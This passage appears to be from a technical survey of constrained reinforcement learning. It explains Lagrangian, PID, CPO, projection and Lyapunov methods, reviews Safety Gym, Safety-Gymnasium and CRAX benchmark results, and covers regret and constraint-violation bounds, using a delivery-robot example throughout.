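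With β = 1, a collision raises the delivery robot's λ by 0.96 and a trip without one lowers it by 0.04. The robot takes the short road while λ is below 40 and the long road while it is above. Each collision therefore takes 24 trips without a collision to cancel, and λ can hover around 40 only if the robot collides on one trip in 25, which is exactly the limit. The multiplier works as a memory of past collisions. (Another method instead adds the remaining cost budget to the state, to control the cost of each episode.)

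In a simulation where the agent had to spend a minimum share of its time in each of four regions, ranging from 5% to 20%, all 100 runs of 200,000 steps met the requirements. However, the designer cannot stop the updates and deploy the current policy, because that policy on its own may be far from feasible. The guarantee also covers only the long run, so the cost can exceed the limit for a while. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues found that these excesses were larger for ordinary primal-dual learning, which has to relearn its policy each time λ crosses a threshold. In one run, λ crossed the threshold after about 382,000 rollouts, but the policy did not change until about 390,000.

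### Averaging, regularisation and damping

The simplest remedy for oscillation is to save every policy produced during training and deploy one at random. For the delivery robot, a policy drawn from the five rounds in the table takes the short road with probability 0.4. Most guarantees for primal-dual methods apply to such mixtures. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026) object in *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* that storing the policies takes a lot of memory and that any policy drawn from the mixture may violate the constraints badly. If a company drew one policy for each robot in a fleet and kept it, about 40% of the robots would collide at two and a half times the permitted rate. Averaging the networks' weights would save memory, but it does not produce the average policy.

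Regularised methods change the objective so that the last policy converges. They usually add a bonus of τ times the policy's entropy, a measure of its randomness. The robot's best response to a multiplier is then

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(4 − 0.1λ)/τ)),

which falls smoothly from near 1 to near 0 as λ passes 40. With τ = 1, p is 0.5 at λ = 40 and reaches 0.4 at about λ = 44, where the update can come to rest. The bonus also encourages randomness in states where it is useless, so τ has to be small, but a smaller τ makes p more sensitive to λ.

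Ding and colleagues add a second term, τλ²/2, that pulls the multiplier toward zero, and prove that the policy and multiplier converge when both use the same step size. With this term, the cost can settle slightly above the limit, by τλ, but they note that tightening the limit in advance can remove the violation. They also give an unregularised method that extrapolates from recent gradients and converges faster, at a rate that depends on the problem. *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* (2024) proves that a regularised method converges for any number of constraints, assuming each policy's value is known exactly.

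These guarantees have become much stronger. Lu and colleagues estimate that, ignoring constants and logarithms, Ding and colleagues' regularised method needs 1/ε⁶ gradient evaluations to reach an error of ε, while their own needs 1/ε³·⁵. For ε = 0.1, that is a million evaluations versus about 3,200. They also drop the assumption that an episode can start in any state, which fails for a robot that always leaves from the same depot. On a problem with one state and two actions, like the choice of roads, their method converged while an earlier primal-dual method kept oscillating.

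Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, borrow a remedy from control engineering. They observe that the usual update makes λ a running total of past violations, which engineers call integral control. Such a total keeps rising for as long as the cost is above the limit, so it peaks just as the cost comes back down to the limit, and the large penalty then pushes the cost too low. Their rule adds two terms:

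λ = [ K_P Δ + K_I I + K_D D ]₊.

Δ is the current excess cost, J_c − d, I is the running total of Δ (never allowed below zero), and D is the rise in cost since the last update, or zero if the cost fell. The designer chooses the weights K_P, K_I and K_D. The proportional term, K_P Δ, reacts at once to a violation, and the derivative term, K_D D, reacts to a rising cost before the cost reaches the limit.

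The delivery robot shows why the proportional term helps. Suppose the robot changes p gradually, at the rate 4 − 0.1λ, and λ changes at the rate β(0.1p − 0.04). Differentiating once more gives

p″ = −0.01β (p − 0.4),

the equation of a spring without friction, so p swings around 0.4 indefinitely. The proportional term adds −0.01 K_P p′, which acts as friction, and p settles at 0.4.

In Safety Gym, Stooke and colleagues found that the ordinary multiplier made costs oscillate or overshoot in most environments. Proportional control removed most of the oscillation while keeping rewards high. Raising K_I alone also stopped the oscillation, but λ then swung between extremes and the agent earned less reward. Stooke and colleagues left a rigorous analysis of the new terms to future work. The benefit may also depend on the task and tuning. *Saute RL* (2022), which introduces a competing method, found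 no significant difference between PID control and an ordinary Lagrangian method, even after considerable tuning. In its test with a simulated car, PID had a lower mean cost (13.7 against 16.7) but a higher 99th-percentile cost (83 against 64).

### Whether another reward could replace the constraint

Because the duality gap is zero, a CMDP has the same optimal value as an ordinary MDP with the reward r − λ*c, once λ*d is added to the latter. An optimal policy of the CMDP is also optimal for this penalised reward. But if the CMDP requires randomisation, a policy can be optimal for the penalised reward without being optimal for the CMDP. No other reward on the same states and actions can fix this, because every ordinary MDP has a deterministic optimal policy.

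The question bears on Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis, which holds that any goal can be understood as maximising the expected sum of a single reward. Szepesvári concludes that the hypothesis is too limiting for problems with constraints on value. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues set out to specify exactly what conditions goals must satisfy for it to hold. The delivery company's preferences violate one of these conditions. The company prefers a 40/60 mixture of the roads to either road alone, but the expected reward of a mixture is a weighted average of the two roads' expected rewards, so it can't exceed the higher of the two.

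A single reward is enough in some special cases. In a finite CMDP where costs are never negative and the limit is zero, any penalty above the smallest optimal multiplier gives the right policy. The method of Calvo-Fullana and colleagues also trains the agent on an ordinary reward, but it has to enlarge the state and change λ during deployment.

### When the transition model is uncertain

The zero gap depends on the policy facing one fixed set of transition probabilities. A designer who is unsure of them may want a policy that performs well, and satisfies the constraints, under the worst model in some plausible set. Ma, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality*, showed that the gap can then be positive. (A gap can also arise when several agents choose their actions independently.)

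Their counterexample has two states, A and B, and starts in A. Each step in A earns 1 unit of reward. Each step in B earns no reward but adds to a second total, which must reach a minimum. In A, the agent can stay or try to move to B, which succeeds with a probability between 0.25 and 0.75. From B it always returns to A. The worst case for the reward is a success probability of 0.75, but for the constraint it is 0.25.

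Ma and colleagues illustrate the duality gap with γ = 0.5 and a required total of 1, but no policy can meet that requirement because none can guarantee more than 2/9. Their formulas give a gap if the requirement is 1/9. The best feasible reward is then 1.70, achieved by trying to move with probability 8/17, and the dual value is about 1.73.

Mixing occupancy measures no longer works here. An agent that tosses a fair coin at the start to choose between always staying and always trying to move is guaranteed a reward of 1.73 and a second total of 1/9. To match this mixture's occupancy measure, a stationary policy must try to move with probability 8/17 when attempts usually fail and 8/19 when they usually succeed, so no single stationary policy matches it in both cases. The gap therefore depends on which policies the designer allows, and allowing the initial coin toss closes it in this example.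 Ma and colleagues mention a 2024 proof by Zhang and colleagues that the gap is zero for a different class of policies.

Rectified Robust Policy Optimization (RRPO) uses no multipliers. At each iteration it estimates the policy's worst-case reward and constraint values. If the policy violates a constraint by more than a set tolerance, RRPO updates the policy to reduce that violation. Otherwise it updates the policy to increase the reward, and it records the best policy so far that meets the constraints within the tolerance.

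After T iterations, the loss of reward and the constraint violation are both at most of order 1/√T + c, where c is the largest difference between any two models in the set. More training shrinks only the first term, so a substantial error can remain if the models differ widely. The paper's original version omitted c, and Ma and colleagues corrected the theorem after public review. They report that a 2025 method by Kitamura and colleagues avoids this residual error but needs on the order of 1/ε⁴ iterations, instead of 1/ε², to reach an error of ε.

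In experiments, RRPO satisfied worst-case constraints that a similar algorithm without robustness could violate. The comparison supports planning for the worst case, but it does not show that dropping multipliers helps, because the other algorithm doesn't use them either. Ma and colleagues note that a primal-dual method could still converge to the best policy when the duality gap is positive.

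## Constrained policy optimisation and other deep learning algorithms

In deep RL, the policy is a neural network with thousands of adjustable parameters, written together as θ. The transition probabilities are usually unknown, so the agent can only estimate reward and cost by running the policy and recording what happens.

### Two value estimates and one update

In most deep RL algorithms for CMDPs, the agent repeatedly runs its current policy for a batch of steps and records the reward and cost at each step. Ray and colleagues used batches of 30,000 steps for their simpler robots. The agent then trains two networks, called critics, to estimate the expected future reward and the expected future cost from a given state. The reward advantage, A_r(s, a), is the expected return after taking action a in state s minus the policy's expected return from s. The cost advantage, A_c(s, a), is the same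 difference for cost, so a positive value marks an action that is riskier than the policy's average in that state.

A multiplier method combines the reward advantage A_r and the cost advantage A_c into A_r − λA_c, and makes actions with a positive total more likely. If cutting a corner has a reward advantage of 2 and a cost advantage of 0.5, the total is 1.5 at λ = 1 and −3 at λ = 10, so the same samples make cutting the corner more likely at λ = 1 and less likely at λ = 10. The method also estimates the cost from these samples and uses that estimate to update λ.

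The advantages are only reliable for policies similar to the one that produced the samples, so an update must not change the policy too much. Trust region policy optimization (TRPO, 2015) sets a hard limit on the change. Proximal policy optimization (PPO, 2017) is simpler and removes the incentive to change an action's probability by more than a set proportion, such as 20%. Adding a multiplier to these algorithms gives TRPO-Lagrangian and PPO-Lagrangian. According to *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning* (2025), multiplier methods dominate safe RL without a model of the environment.

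Other versions reuse old experience, usually by drawing the states for the policy update from stored data (*SGPC*, 2026). These methods need fewer samples, but *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning* warns that their value estimates are biased.

### The surrogate problem

With a multiplier, the policy may break the limit while λ is still adjusting. In *Constrained Policy Optimization*, Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) wanted every policy during training to satisfy the constraint. Their ideal update would choose the policy with the highest return among those that are close to the current policy, π_k, and within the limit. But the agent cannot measure a candidate policy's cost without running it.

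Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) predicts that cost from data the agent already has. The prediction starts from an exact identity for any candidate π:

J_c(π) = J_c(π_k) + E[ A_c(s, a) ] / (1 − γ)

The advantages are those of π_k, while the actions come from π and the states from π's occupancy measure. The agent doesn't know how often π would visit each state, so CPO substitutes the frequencies for π_k. The update then solves a surrogate problem:

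maximise E[ A_r(s, a) ] over policies π

subject to J_c(π_k) + E[ A_c(s, a) ] / (1 − γ) ≤ d and D(π, π_k) ≤ δ.

D is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, averaged over the states that π_k visits. The policies with D ≤ δ form the trust region.

For example, suppose a robot collides only if it turns left at two junctions in a row, and it currently turns left at each with probability 0.1. Without discounting, its expected cost is 0.01. If it turned left with probability 0.2, the true cost would be 0.04, but the surrogate predicts 0.03. This is because the robot would reach the second junction after a left turn twice as often, while the surrogate still uses the old frequency. A trust region with δ = 0.01 would limit the new probability to about 0.145, for which the surrogate predicts a cost of 0.019 and the true cost is 0.021.

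### How far the cost can exceed the limit

Achiam and colleagues prove that the old state frequencies make the surrogate underestimate the cost by at most

2γε/(1 − γ)² × (average total variation distance).

The total variation distance in a state is half the sum of the absolute changes in the action probabilities. To find ε, take the new policy's average cost advantage in each state, ignore its sign, and choose the largest value. A standard inequality limits the average distance to √(δ/2), which gives the worst-case cost after one update:

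J_c(π_{k+1}) ≤ d + √(2δ) · γ · ε / (1 − γ)².

With δ = 0.01, the average distance is at most 0.07, so the update shifts about 7% of the action probability in an average state. That is a small change, but for γ = 0.99 the factor multiplying ε is

0.1414 × 0.99 / 0.0001 ≈ 1,400.

If each step costs 0 or 1, no policy can have a discounted cost above 100, so the bound rules out nothing once ε exceeds about 0.07. To guarantee an excess of at most 1 when ε = 1, the designer would need δ ≈ 5 × 10⁻⁹, about two million times smaller than 0.01. Most of the looseness comes from the long horizon, since with γ = 0.9 the factor is only about 13.

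A smaller update also tends to reduce ε, because the old policy's average advantage is zero in every state. But ε is a maximum over all states, while the trust region limits only the average change over visited states. The policy can therefore change a lot in a rarely visited state, and that state can determine ε.

Achiam and colleagues also derive an update that subtracts a penalty for changing the policy and adds a matching margin to the predicted cost. In theory, this update never lowers the return or exceeds the cost limit. They replaced it with the trust region because, when γ is near 1, the penalties are so large that the policy would barely change.

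### The practical update

Solving the surrogate problem exactly is impractical for a neural network. CPO approximates the reward and cost as linear functions of the parameters and the KL divergence as a quadratic one. If x is the change in the parameters, the problem becomes

maximise g·x subject to c + b·x ≤ 0 and ½ xᵀHx ≤ δ,

where g and b are the estimated gradients of reward and cost, c is the current cost minus the limit, and the matrix H describes how quickly the KL divergence grows in each direction. With one constraint, the problem has a closed-form solution. It moves the parameters in the direction H⁻¹(g − νb), where ν is a multiplier that CPO calculates from scratch for each update. Inverting H would be too expensive, so the algorithm approximates the products it needs.

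Suppose there are two parameters, H is the identity matrix, and δ = 0.005, so the step can be at most 0.1 long. Increasing either parameter raises the reward at the same rate, so g = (1, 1), but only increasing the first raises the cost, so b = (1, 0).

| Current cost | Update | ν |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 below the limit | (0.071, 0.071) | 0 |
| 0.05 below | (0.05, 0.087) | 0.42 |
| 0.05 above | (−0.05, 0.087) | 1.58 |
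| 0.2 above | (−0.1, 0) | None (recovery step) |

In the first row, the constraint has no effect. In the second and third, the update increases the first parameter less, or reduces it, and uses the rest of the step on the parameter that doesn't affect the cost. An ordinary multiplier might need many updates to rise from 0.42 to 1.58. In the last row, no step within the trust region can bring the cost back to the limit, so CPO ignores the reward and reduces the cost as fast as it can.

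The approximations may be poor for the proposed step, so CPO tests the step against the sampled surrogate constraints and shortens it until they hold. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes CPO as more mathematically structured than PPO-Lagrangian but more complex to implement.

The worst-case bound covers exact solutions of the surrogate problem, not this approximation or the sampling error in g, b and c. Achiam and colleagues therefore trained a model to predict the probability that the agent will soon enter an unsafe state, and added this probability to the cost as a safety margin.

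### The first experiments

Achiam and colleagues trained a simulated point mass, a four-legged "ant" and a simple humanoid. In the Circle task, the robot earned reward for running in a wide circle but had to stay inside a narrower safe area. In Gather, it collected apples and avoided bombs. They compared CPO with a multiplier method that used the same trust-region updates, using 5 random seeds for the point-mass tasks and 10 for the others.

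CPO kept the cost close to the limit in every task, and almost exactly at it for the point mass. The multiplier method usually met the limit by the end of training but not throughout. In one ant task, its cost jumped after about 350 iterations, when the ant learned to run. Starting the multiplier at 1,000 kept the point mass within the limit but could greatly reduce its reward.

Fixed penalties did worse than CPO. With a penalty of 1, the ant earned a high reward but incurred a very high cost, and with a penalty of 5, it never learned to earn any reward. For most tasks, the main comparison plots the cost with the safety margin included, because CPO constrained that quantity. In a separate test without the margin, CPO still nearly met the true limit.

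### Projection methods

Projection methods split CPO's update into two steps. *Projection-Based Constrained Policy Optimization* (PCPO), which needs no line search, first takes a step that improves the reward and then moves the policy to the nearest point that satisfies the approximate constraint.

In the two-parameter example, the first step is always (0.071, 0.071). If the cost is 0.05 below the limit, the projection changes this to (0.05, 0.071), which satisfies the constraint but gains less reward than CPO's update. If the cost is 0.2 above the limit, the result is (−0.2, 0.071). This step leaves the trust region, but according to the linear approximation it restores feasibility in one update, whereas CPO would need a second. The paper presents such recovery as an advantage and proves bounds on the loss of reward and the constraint violation in each update.

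First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space (FOCOPS) first finds the best updated policy, whether or not the network can represent it. It then fits the network to that policy using ordinary gradients, which avoids the matrix H. Other methods, such as C-TRPO (2025), build the constraint into the trust region itself. *CSPO* (2026) includes C-TRPO, CPO and PCPO among its baselines.

### Turning the limit into a local test

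CPO checks one number for the whole policy. *Lyapunov-based Safe Policy Optimization for Continuous Control* (Yinlam Chow and colleagues, 2019) instead tests the policy's choice in each state, and a policy that passes in every state must also meet the overall limit. It builds this test from Lyapunov functions, which control engineers use to prove that a system is stable.

In a CMDP, the Lyapunov function L(s) acts as an allowance for future cost. The allowance in the starting state must be at most d, and in every state the policy must satisfy

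Σ π(a | s) [ c(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) L(s′) ] ≤ L(s).

The expected cost of the next step plus the next state's discounted allowance must not exceed the current state's allowance. Applying this inequality repeatedly from the start shows that the policy's total expected cost is at most L(s₀), and so at most d.

One way to construct L is to start from a feasible policy, calculate its expected future cost from each state, and spread the unused part of the cost limit over the steps ahead. The delivery robot can start by always taking the long road, which leaves the whole limit of 0.04 unused. If a trip has two steps, leaving the depot and driving along the road, each step gets 0.02. The robot can then take the short road with probability 0.2, which adds 0.02 to the expected cost. That policy leaves 0.02 unused, so the next one can raise the probability to 0.3. Later policies can raise it to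 0.35, 0.375 and so on toward the optimal 0.4, and every policy in the sequence is feasible.

The method needs a feasible policy to start from. Its guarantee also assumes exact values, and a neural network only estimates them.

Harsh Satija and colleagues proposed a different local test in 2020, based on backward value functions. A backward value function estimates the average cost the agent has incurred by the time it reaches a state. The test requires this past cost plus the expected future cost to be at most d in every state. Suppose half the robots that reach a junction took a route with an expected cost of 0.06 and the other half took a safe one. Their average past cost is 0.03, so under a limit of 0.04 the expected future cost from there can be at most 0.01.

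This test can be much stricter than the original constraint. If the short road is a state of its own, a robot on it has an expected total cost of 0.1, so the test excludes the road entirely and the reward falls from 7.6 to 6. None of the benchmarks below includes either kind of local test, so they don't show how these methods compare with the rest.

### Safety Gym reverses the first result

In 2019, two years after introducing CPO, Achiam helped to test it on Safety Gym, with less favourable results. The benchmark had 18 constrained environments in which a point-shaped robot, a car or a four-legged robot had to reach goals, press buttons or push a box while avoiding hazards. The limit allowed the robot to be in an unsafe situation for an average of 25 of the 1,000 steps in each episode.

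Ray and colleagues compared each method with unconstrained PPO. Averaged over all environments, CPO earned 78% of PPO's reward but still had 59% of PPO's excess cost (cost above the limit). PPO-Lagrangian had only 2.6% of PPO's excess cost and TRPO-Lagrangian 1.8%, but they earned only 24% and 33% of its reward. For the four-legged robot, PPO-Lagrangian's average reward was zero. OpenAI called the multiplier methods' advantage over CPO surprising because it overturned the earlier finding.

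Ray and colleagues attribute CPO's failure to approximation errors and infer that Safety Gym's environments are harder than those in earlier tests. They used only three random seeds per environment, tuned the algorithms by hand, and left out the learned safety margin from 2017. Chance is unlikely to explain the main result, since CPO's excess was more than 20 times that of either multiplier method. The comparison between PPO-Lagrangian and TRPO-Lagrangian is less reliable.

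### Safety-Gymnasium and OmniSafe

*Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) extended the benchmark with more robots and with speed tasks, in which a robot runs forward and incurs a cost when it goes too fast. The table shows the number of tasks on which each method's average cost was within the limit. Rewards are relative to unconstrained PPO and can exceed 1 because PPO doesn't always find the best policy.

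| Method | Navigation tasks within the limit (of 20) | Speed tasks within the limit (of 6) | Average navigation reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | 14 | 5 | 0.36 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 8 | 4 | 0.64 |
| CPO | 8 | 6 | 0.67 |
| PCPO | 9 | 6 | 0.40 |
| FOCOPS | 7 | 5 | 0.35 |

PCPO earned less reward than CPO and had a slightly lower average cost, as expected from the two-parameter example. Violations on navigation tasks were often large. CPO reached 4.0 times the limit on one task, PPO-Lagrangian 2.6 times and FOCOPS 4.5 times. Ji and colleagues write that every constrained method met the limit on the speed tasks, but their results include exceptions. The largest was TRPO-Lagrangian with a humanoid, at 2.4 times the limit. They also found that PPO-Lagrangian's cost oscillated more than CPO's.

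The same algorithm can perform very differently depending on its implementation. On a task where a car presses buttons, FOCOPS incurred 6.0 times the permitted cost in its original code but 1.2 times in Ji and colleagues' version, which also earned much less reward. On another car task, CPO incurred 2.5 times the permitted cost in OpenAI's code and 1.6 times in Ji and colleagues' version. Some of CPO's poor results in 2019 may therefore be due to its implementation, although the newer version still exceeded the limit.

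OmniSafe's *On-Policy Algorithms* reports results from another software library, also with a cost limit of 25. CPO's average cost was within the limit on all six speed tasks but above it on all eight navigation tasks, where it ranged from 29 to 49. TRPO-Lagrangian met the limit on only two of the navigation tasks, but was less than 2 above it on three more. PPO-Lagrangian met the limit on three of the eight.

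An agent can keep to a safe speed and still earn a good reward. In the ant task, unconstrained TRPO earned a reward of about 6,000 at a cost of 933, while CPO earned 3,100 at a cost of 14. On the harder navigation tasks, the agent can lose most of its reward and still break the limit. In one car task, TRPO earned 32 at a cost of 191. Adding a multiplier cut the reward to 3.7 and the cost to 40, which was still above the limit.

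Results also vary widely between runs and between implementations. PPO-Lagrangian's cost on one car task averaged 22, within the limit, but the standard deviation was 32. On the button task with the car, its cost averaged 56 in OmniSafe and about 12 in Ji and colleagues' tests. A ranking based on a few tasks or one implementation is therefore weak evidence about the algorithms themselves.

### Comparisons from 2026

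Faster simulation has made larger comparisons possible. In *CRAX*, Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) tested unconstrained PPO and seven safe RL methods, which did not include CPO, on eight tasks at three levels of difficulty. They trained each policy for 500 million steps, 50 times as many as OmniSafe used, with ten seeds and a constraint limit of 25.

| Method | Tasks within the limit (of 24) | Tasks with the highest reward within the limit |
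|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | 23 | 2 |
| FOCOPS | 20 | 6 |
| PPO with PID control of the multiplier | 19 | 1 |
| P3O (a penalty that grows after violations) | 17 | 8 |
| CRPO (alternates between reward and cost) | 14 | 3 |
| PPO with a fixed penalty | 12 | 1 |
| PPO with the remaining budget in the state | 6 | 1 |
| Unconstrained PPO | 3 | 2 |

PPO-Lagrangian was the most reliable at meeting the limit but rarely earned the most reward. P3O was the least reliable at meeting the limit but often earned the most reward. On all but one task at the easiest level, P3O exceeded the limit during training by more than the three other methods compared. A few of the tests were undemanding, and even unconstrained PPO stayed within the limit on two of the easiest tasks.

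PPO-Lagrangian also adapted when Tomilin and colleagues changed the limit to 15 or 35. Tightening it by 10 reduced the reward by much more than loosening it by 10 increased it. This pattern is expected for optimal policies because the best reward V(d) is concave. When the agents had to learn from camera images, they earned less reward and had more trouble meeting the limit. On five of the eight tasks, no method learned a useful policy from images.

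Some recent comparisons are less favourable to multipliers. *SteinGate* (2026) found that PPO-Lagrangian and TRPO-Lagrangian stayed above the limit, and that PCPO repeatedly exceeded it. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also reports frequent violations by existing multiplier methods. Both papers propose a competing method, which reduces the incentive to tune the older ones well. CRAX tested only existing algorithms and searched for good settings for each, so its evidence is stronger, but only for its own tasks and long training runs.

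New methods still trade reward for safety. *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (2026) reports that, on a racing-car task, its algorithm had fewer episodes that broke the limit than two other recent algorithms did, but earned less reward.

To measure how much the number of seeds matters, Tomilin and colleagues also repeated the easiest tasks with 20 seeds and calculated 95% confidence intervals for the final reward and cost. The average margin of error was about 90% of the mean with two seeds, 40% with three and 22% with five. On the hardest tasks, it was still about 30% with 20. On two tasks, the interval was narrower with three seeds than with 20 because the first three runs happened to agree, so a paper that used only those three would have reported a precise result that further runs contradicted.

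Ordinary RL settings could matter more than the choice of safety method. PPO-Lagrangian, FOCOPS and the PID version kept the cost near the limit under most settings, but their rewards depended heavily on the ordinary RL ones. In a task where the robot pushes a block, PPO-Lagrangian, the PID version and P3O had rewards between 25 and 34 when PPO allowed an action's probability to change by 30%. Reducing this to 10% raised their rewards to about 81, and all three overtook FOCOPS, which had been ahead.

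## Constraint violations during learning

The limit in a CMDP applies to the final policy that the algorithm returns. An agent that doesn't know the transition probabilities or costs has to try other policies first, and some of them may exceed the limit. These violations are harmless in a simulator, but a robot learning on real roads can cause collisions. CPO is designed to keep every update within the limit, but its worst-case bound is too loose to guarantee this in practice. *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* points out that no algorithm can explore a completely unknown CMDP without violations, because an agent can't tell that an action is unsafe before trying it. Researchers therefore study how small the violations can be and what prior knowledge would prevent them.

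### Regret and cumulative violation

Suppose the agent learns for K episodes and follows policy π_k in episode k. The usual measures are two running totals, where π* is the best feasible policy:

regret = Σ [ J(π*) − J(π_k) ]

violation = Σ [ J_c(π_k) − d ]

Both totals use each policy's expected reward and cost, not the outcome of the episode. A robot can therefore collide while following a feasible policy, or avoid a collision by luck while following an infeasible one.

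Theorists study how fast the totals grow with K. A total is sublinear if its average per episode shrinks to zero as K grows. If regret grows like √K, for example, the average regret falls to a tenth when K is a hundred times larger.

The weakness of these totals is that a cautious episode can cancel a dangerous one. The delivery robot's best feasible policy takes the short road with probability 0.4, for a reward of 7.6 and a cost of 0.04. Suppose the robot instead tries these two policies:

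| Episode | Chance of short road | Expected reward | Regret | Expected cost | Violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 9.2 | −1.6 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| 2 | 0 | 6 | 1.6 | 0 | −0.04 |
| Total | | | 0 | | 0 |

A robot's total constraint violation and total regret can both be zero, as if it had followed the best safe policy throughout, even if its risk of a collision in the first episode was twice the limit. When violations are added with their signs, later episodes below the limit cancel the earlier excess. Regret can cancel too, because an unsafe policy can earn more reward than the best safe one and so offset episodes that earn less.

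Ordinary multiplier methods can behave like this indefinitely. In the five-round cycle described earlier, the robot exceeds the limit by 0.06 twice and stays 0.04 below it three times, so its net violation is zero in every cycle. *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* reports the same behaviour in simulations with five states, five actions and five steps per episode, where the ordinary primal-dual algorithm kept breaking the limit however long it ran. Raising the learning rate made the oscillations faster but did not change their size.

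### Counting only the excesses

The stricter measures, called strong regret and strong violation, replace negative terms with zero before adding:

strong violation = Σ [ J_c(π_k) − d ]₊

Strong regret does the same for reward. In the two-episode example, strong violation is 0.04 and strong regret is 1.6. If the robot alternated between these policies for 1,000 episodes, the totals would be 20 and 800.

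A bound on strong violation also limits the number of bad episodes. If the total is at most V, at most V/ε episodes can exceed the limit by ε or more. If V were √K, at most 25,000 of a million trips, or 2.5%, could have an expected cost of 0.08 or higher.

Yonathan Efroni, Shie Mannor and Matteo Pirotta proved √K bounds on both strong measures in 2020, but their algorithm must solve a large linear program over occupancy measures. They left open whether a primal-dual method could achieve sublinear bounds on these measures. In *Cancellation-Free Regret Bounds for Lagrangian Approaches in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2023), Müller, Ramponi and colleagues proved √K bounds for a Lagrangian method, but it required heavy computation and a known safe policy.

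*Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* gave the first efficient primal-dual algorithm with sublinear strong bounds. It combines the regularisation described earlier with optimistic estimates of the unknown model, and needs no safe policy. However, its bounds grow like K^0.93, which is barely sublinear. Even ignoring constant factors, the bound allows every trip to have an expected cost of 0.08 until the robot has made about 10²⁰ trips. The algorithm did much better in simulation, with settings tuned by experiment.

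*Optimal Strong Regret and Violation in Constrained MDPs via Policy Optimization* (Stradi, Marchesi and colleagues, 2024) reduces both bounds to √K with a multiplier that takes only two values. The multiplier is set to a fixed high value when even an optimistic estimate of the policy's cost exceeds the limit, and to zero otherwise. For the delivery robot, any high value above 40 is enough. With a multiplier of 50, always taking the short road scores 10 − 50 × 0.06 = 7. A feasible policy has no penalty but earns at most 7.6. No policy can score above 7.6, so no episode can offset the regret from another. With estimated costs and transitions this holds only approximately, but the error shrinks as data accumulate. To set the high value, the designer must know the largest margin by which any policy can satisfy the constraints. The method's last policy is also not guaranteed to converge.

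Zuo, Wang and He (2026), in *Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs*, keep total strong violation almost constant, however long learning lasts. Their algorithm, FlexDOME, uses a stricter limit than the real one and relaxes it as it learns. Earlier methods also used such a safety margin, but they only needed the margins to cover the errors in total. Under the strong measure, a surplus in one episode can't make up for a shortfall in another, so FlexDOME's margin has to shrink no faster than the errors in order to eventually cover the error in each episode.

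The margin reduces reward, and FlexDOME's strong regret over K episodes grows like K^(5/6). The margin in episode t is roughly proportional to t^(−1/6), so after a million episodes it is still about a tenth of its original size. In simulations with 20 states, FlexDOME kept violations near zero while two other primal-dual methods oscillated. But Zuo and colleagues multiplied the theoretical margin by 0.00001 because it was too cautious, so the experiments did not test the version covered by the proof.

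### Keeping every episode within the limit

An agent with some prior knowledge can aim for the stronger guarantee that every policy it tries is feasible. It uses its data to calculate a range of plausible rewards and costs for each policy. It then picks the policy with the highest plausible reward among those whose highest plausible cost is within the limit.

Suppose the delivery robot knows that the long road is free of collisions but knows nothing about the short road. The highest plausible chance of a collision there is 1, so the robot can take it with probability 0.04 at most. Each trip on the short road provides more data:

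| Highest plausible chance of a collision | Allowed chance of short road | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | 6.16 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 6.8 |
| 0.125 | 0.32 | 7.28 |
| 0.1 (the true value) | 0.4 | 7.6 |

As long as the true value is never above the estimate, every policy in this sequence is feasible.

The method depends on a known safe policy. If the robot knew nothing about the long road either, the highest plausible cost of every policy would be 1 and none would qualify. The safe policy must also leave a margin. If the long road had an expected cost of exactly 0.04, the robot could not risk even an occasional trip on the short road.

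Optimism keeps the agent from abandoning a good action too early. If the first few trips on the short road happened to be slow and earned an average of 5, a robot that relied on this average would go back to the long road and never try the short one again. An optimistic robot adds a bonus to the reward of actions it has rarely tried, so it keeps testing the short road as far as the cost limit allows. The bonus also has to make up for the pessimistic constraint, which at first excludes the best policy.

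Earlier algorithms of this kind solved linear programs that grew with the number of states. *Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs* (Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) removed this dependence for problems with one constraint and a linear structure, where the transition probabilities, rewards and costs are weighted sums of known features of each state and action.

The algorithm gives the pessimistic cost estimate a weight λ and searches for the smallest λ that produces a policy within the limit. It searches by bisection, repeatedly halving the range that contains the answer. If the largest allowed λ fails, the agent follows the known safe policy for that episode and collects more data.

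Kitamura and colleagues prove that, with high probability, every policy the algorithm deploys satisfies the limit on expected cost. Over K episodes, regret grows like √K, and the number of episodes that use the safe policy grows only with the logarithm of K. Halving ξ, the safe policy's margin, doubles the main term of the regret bound and quadruples the bound on episodes that use the safe policy. They note that all existing safe algorithms have this factor of 1/ξ in their regret, and that whether it is necessary is an open question.

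The bounds can be very large. The bound on the number of episodes that use the safe policy is proportional to n³H⁴/ξ², where n is the number of features, H is the number of steps per episode and ξ is the margin. With 10 features, 10 steps and a margin of 1, this is 10 million episodes, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

If the designer has no safe policy, the agent can look for one first. *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) analyses a method that confines violations to this initial phase. The total violation is at most the largest possible violation in one episode times the number of episodes in the phase, and with high probability every later policy is safe.

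### The price of allowing no violation

Other research studies how many episodes an agent needs before it can return a good policy. Under relaxed feasibility, the policy's reward must be within ε of the best, and its cost may exceed the limit by up to ε. Strict feasibility has the same reward requirement but doesn't allow the cost to exceed the limit.

Liu, Li and Yang (2026), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs*, give the following numbers of episodes, ignoring constants and logarithms:

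relaxed: SAH³/ε²

strict: SAH⁵/(ε²ζ²)

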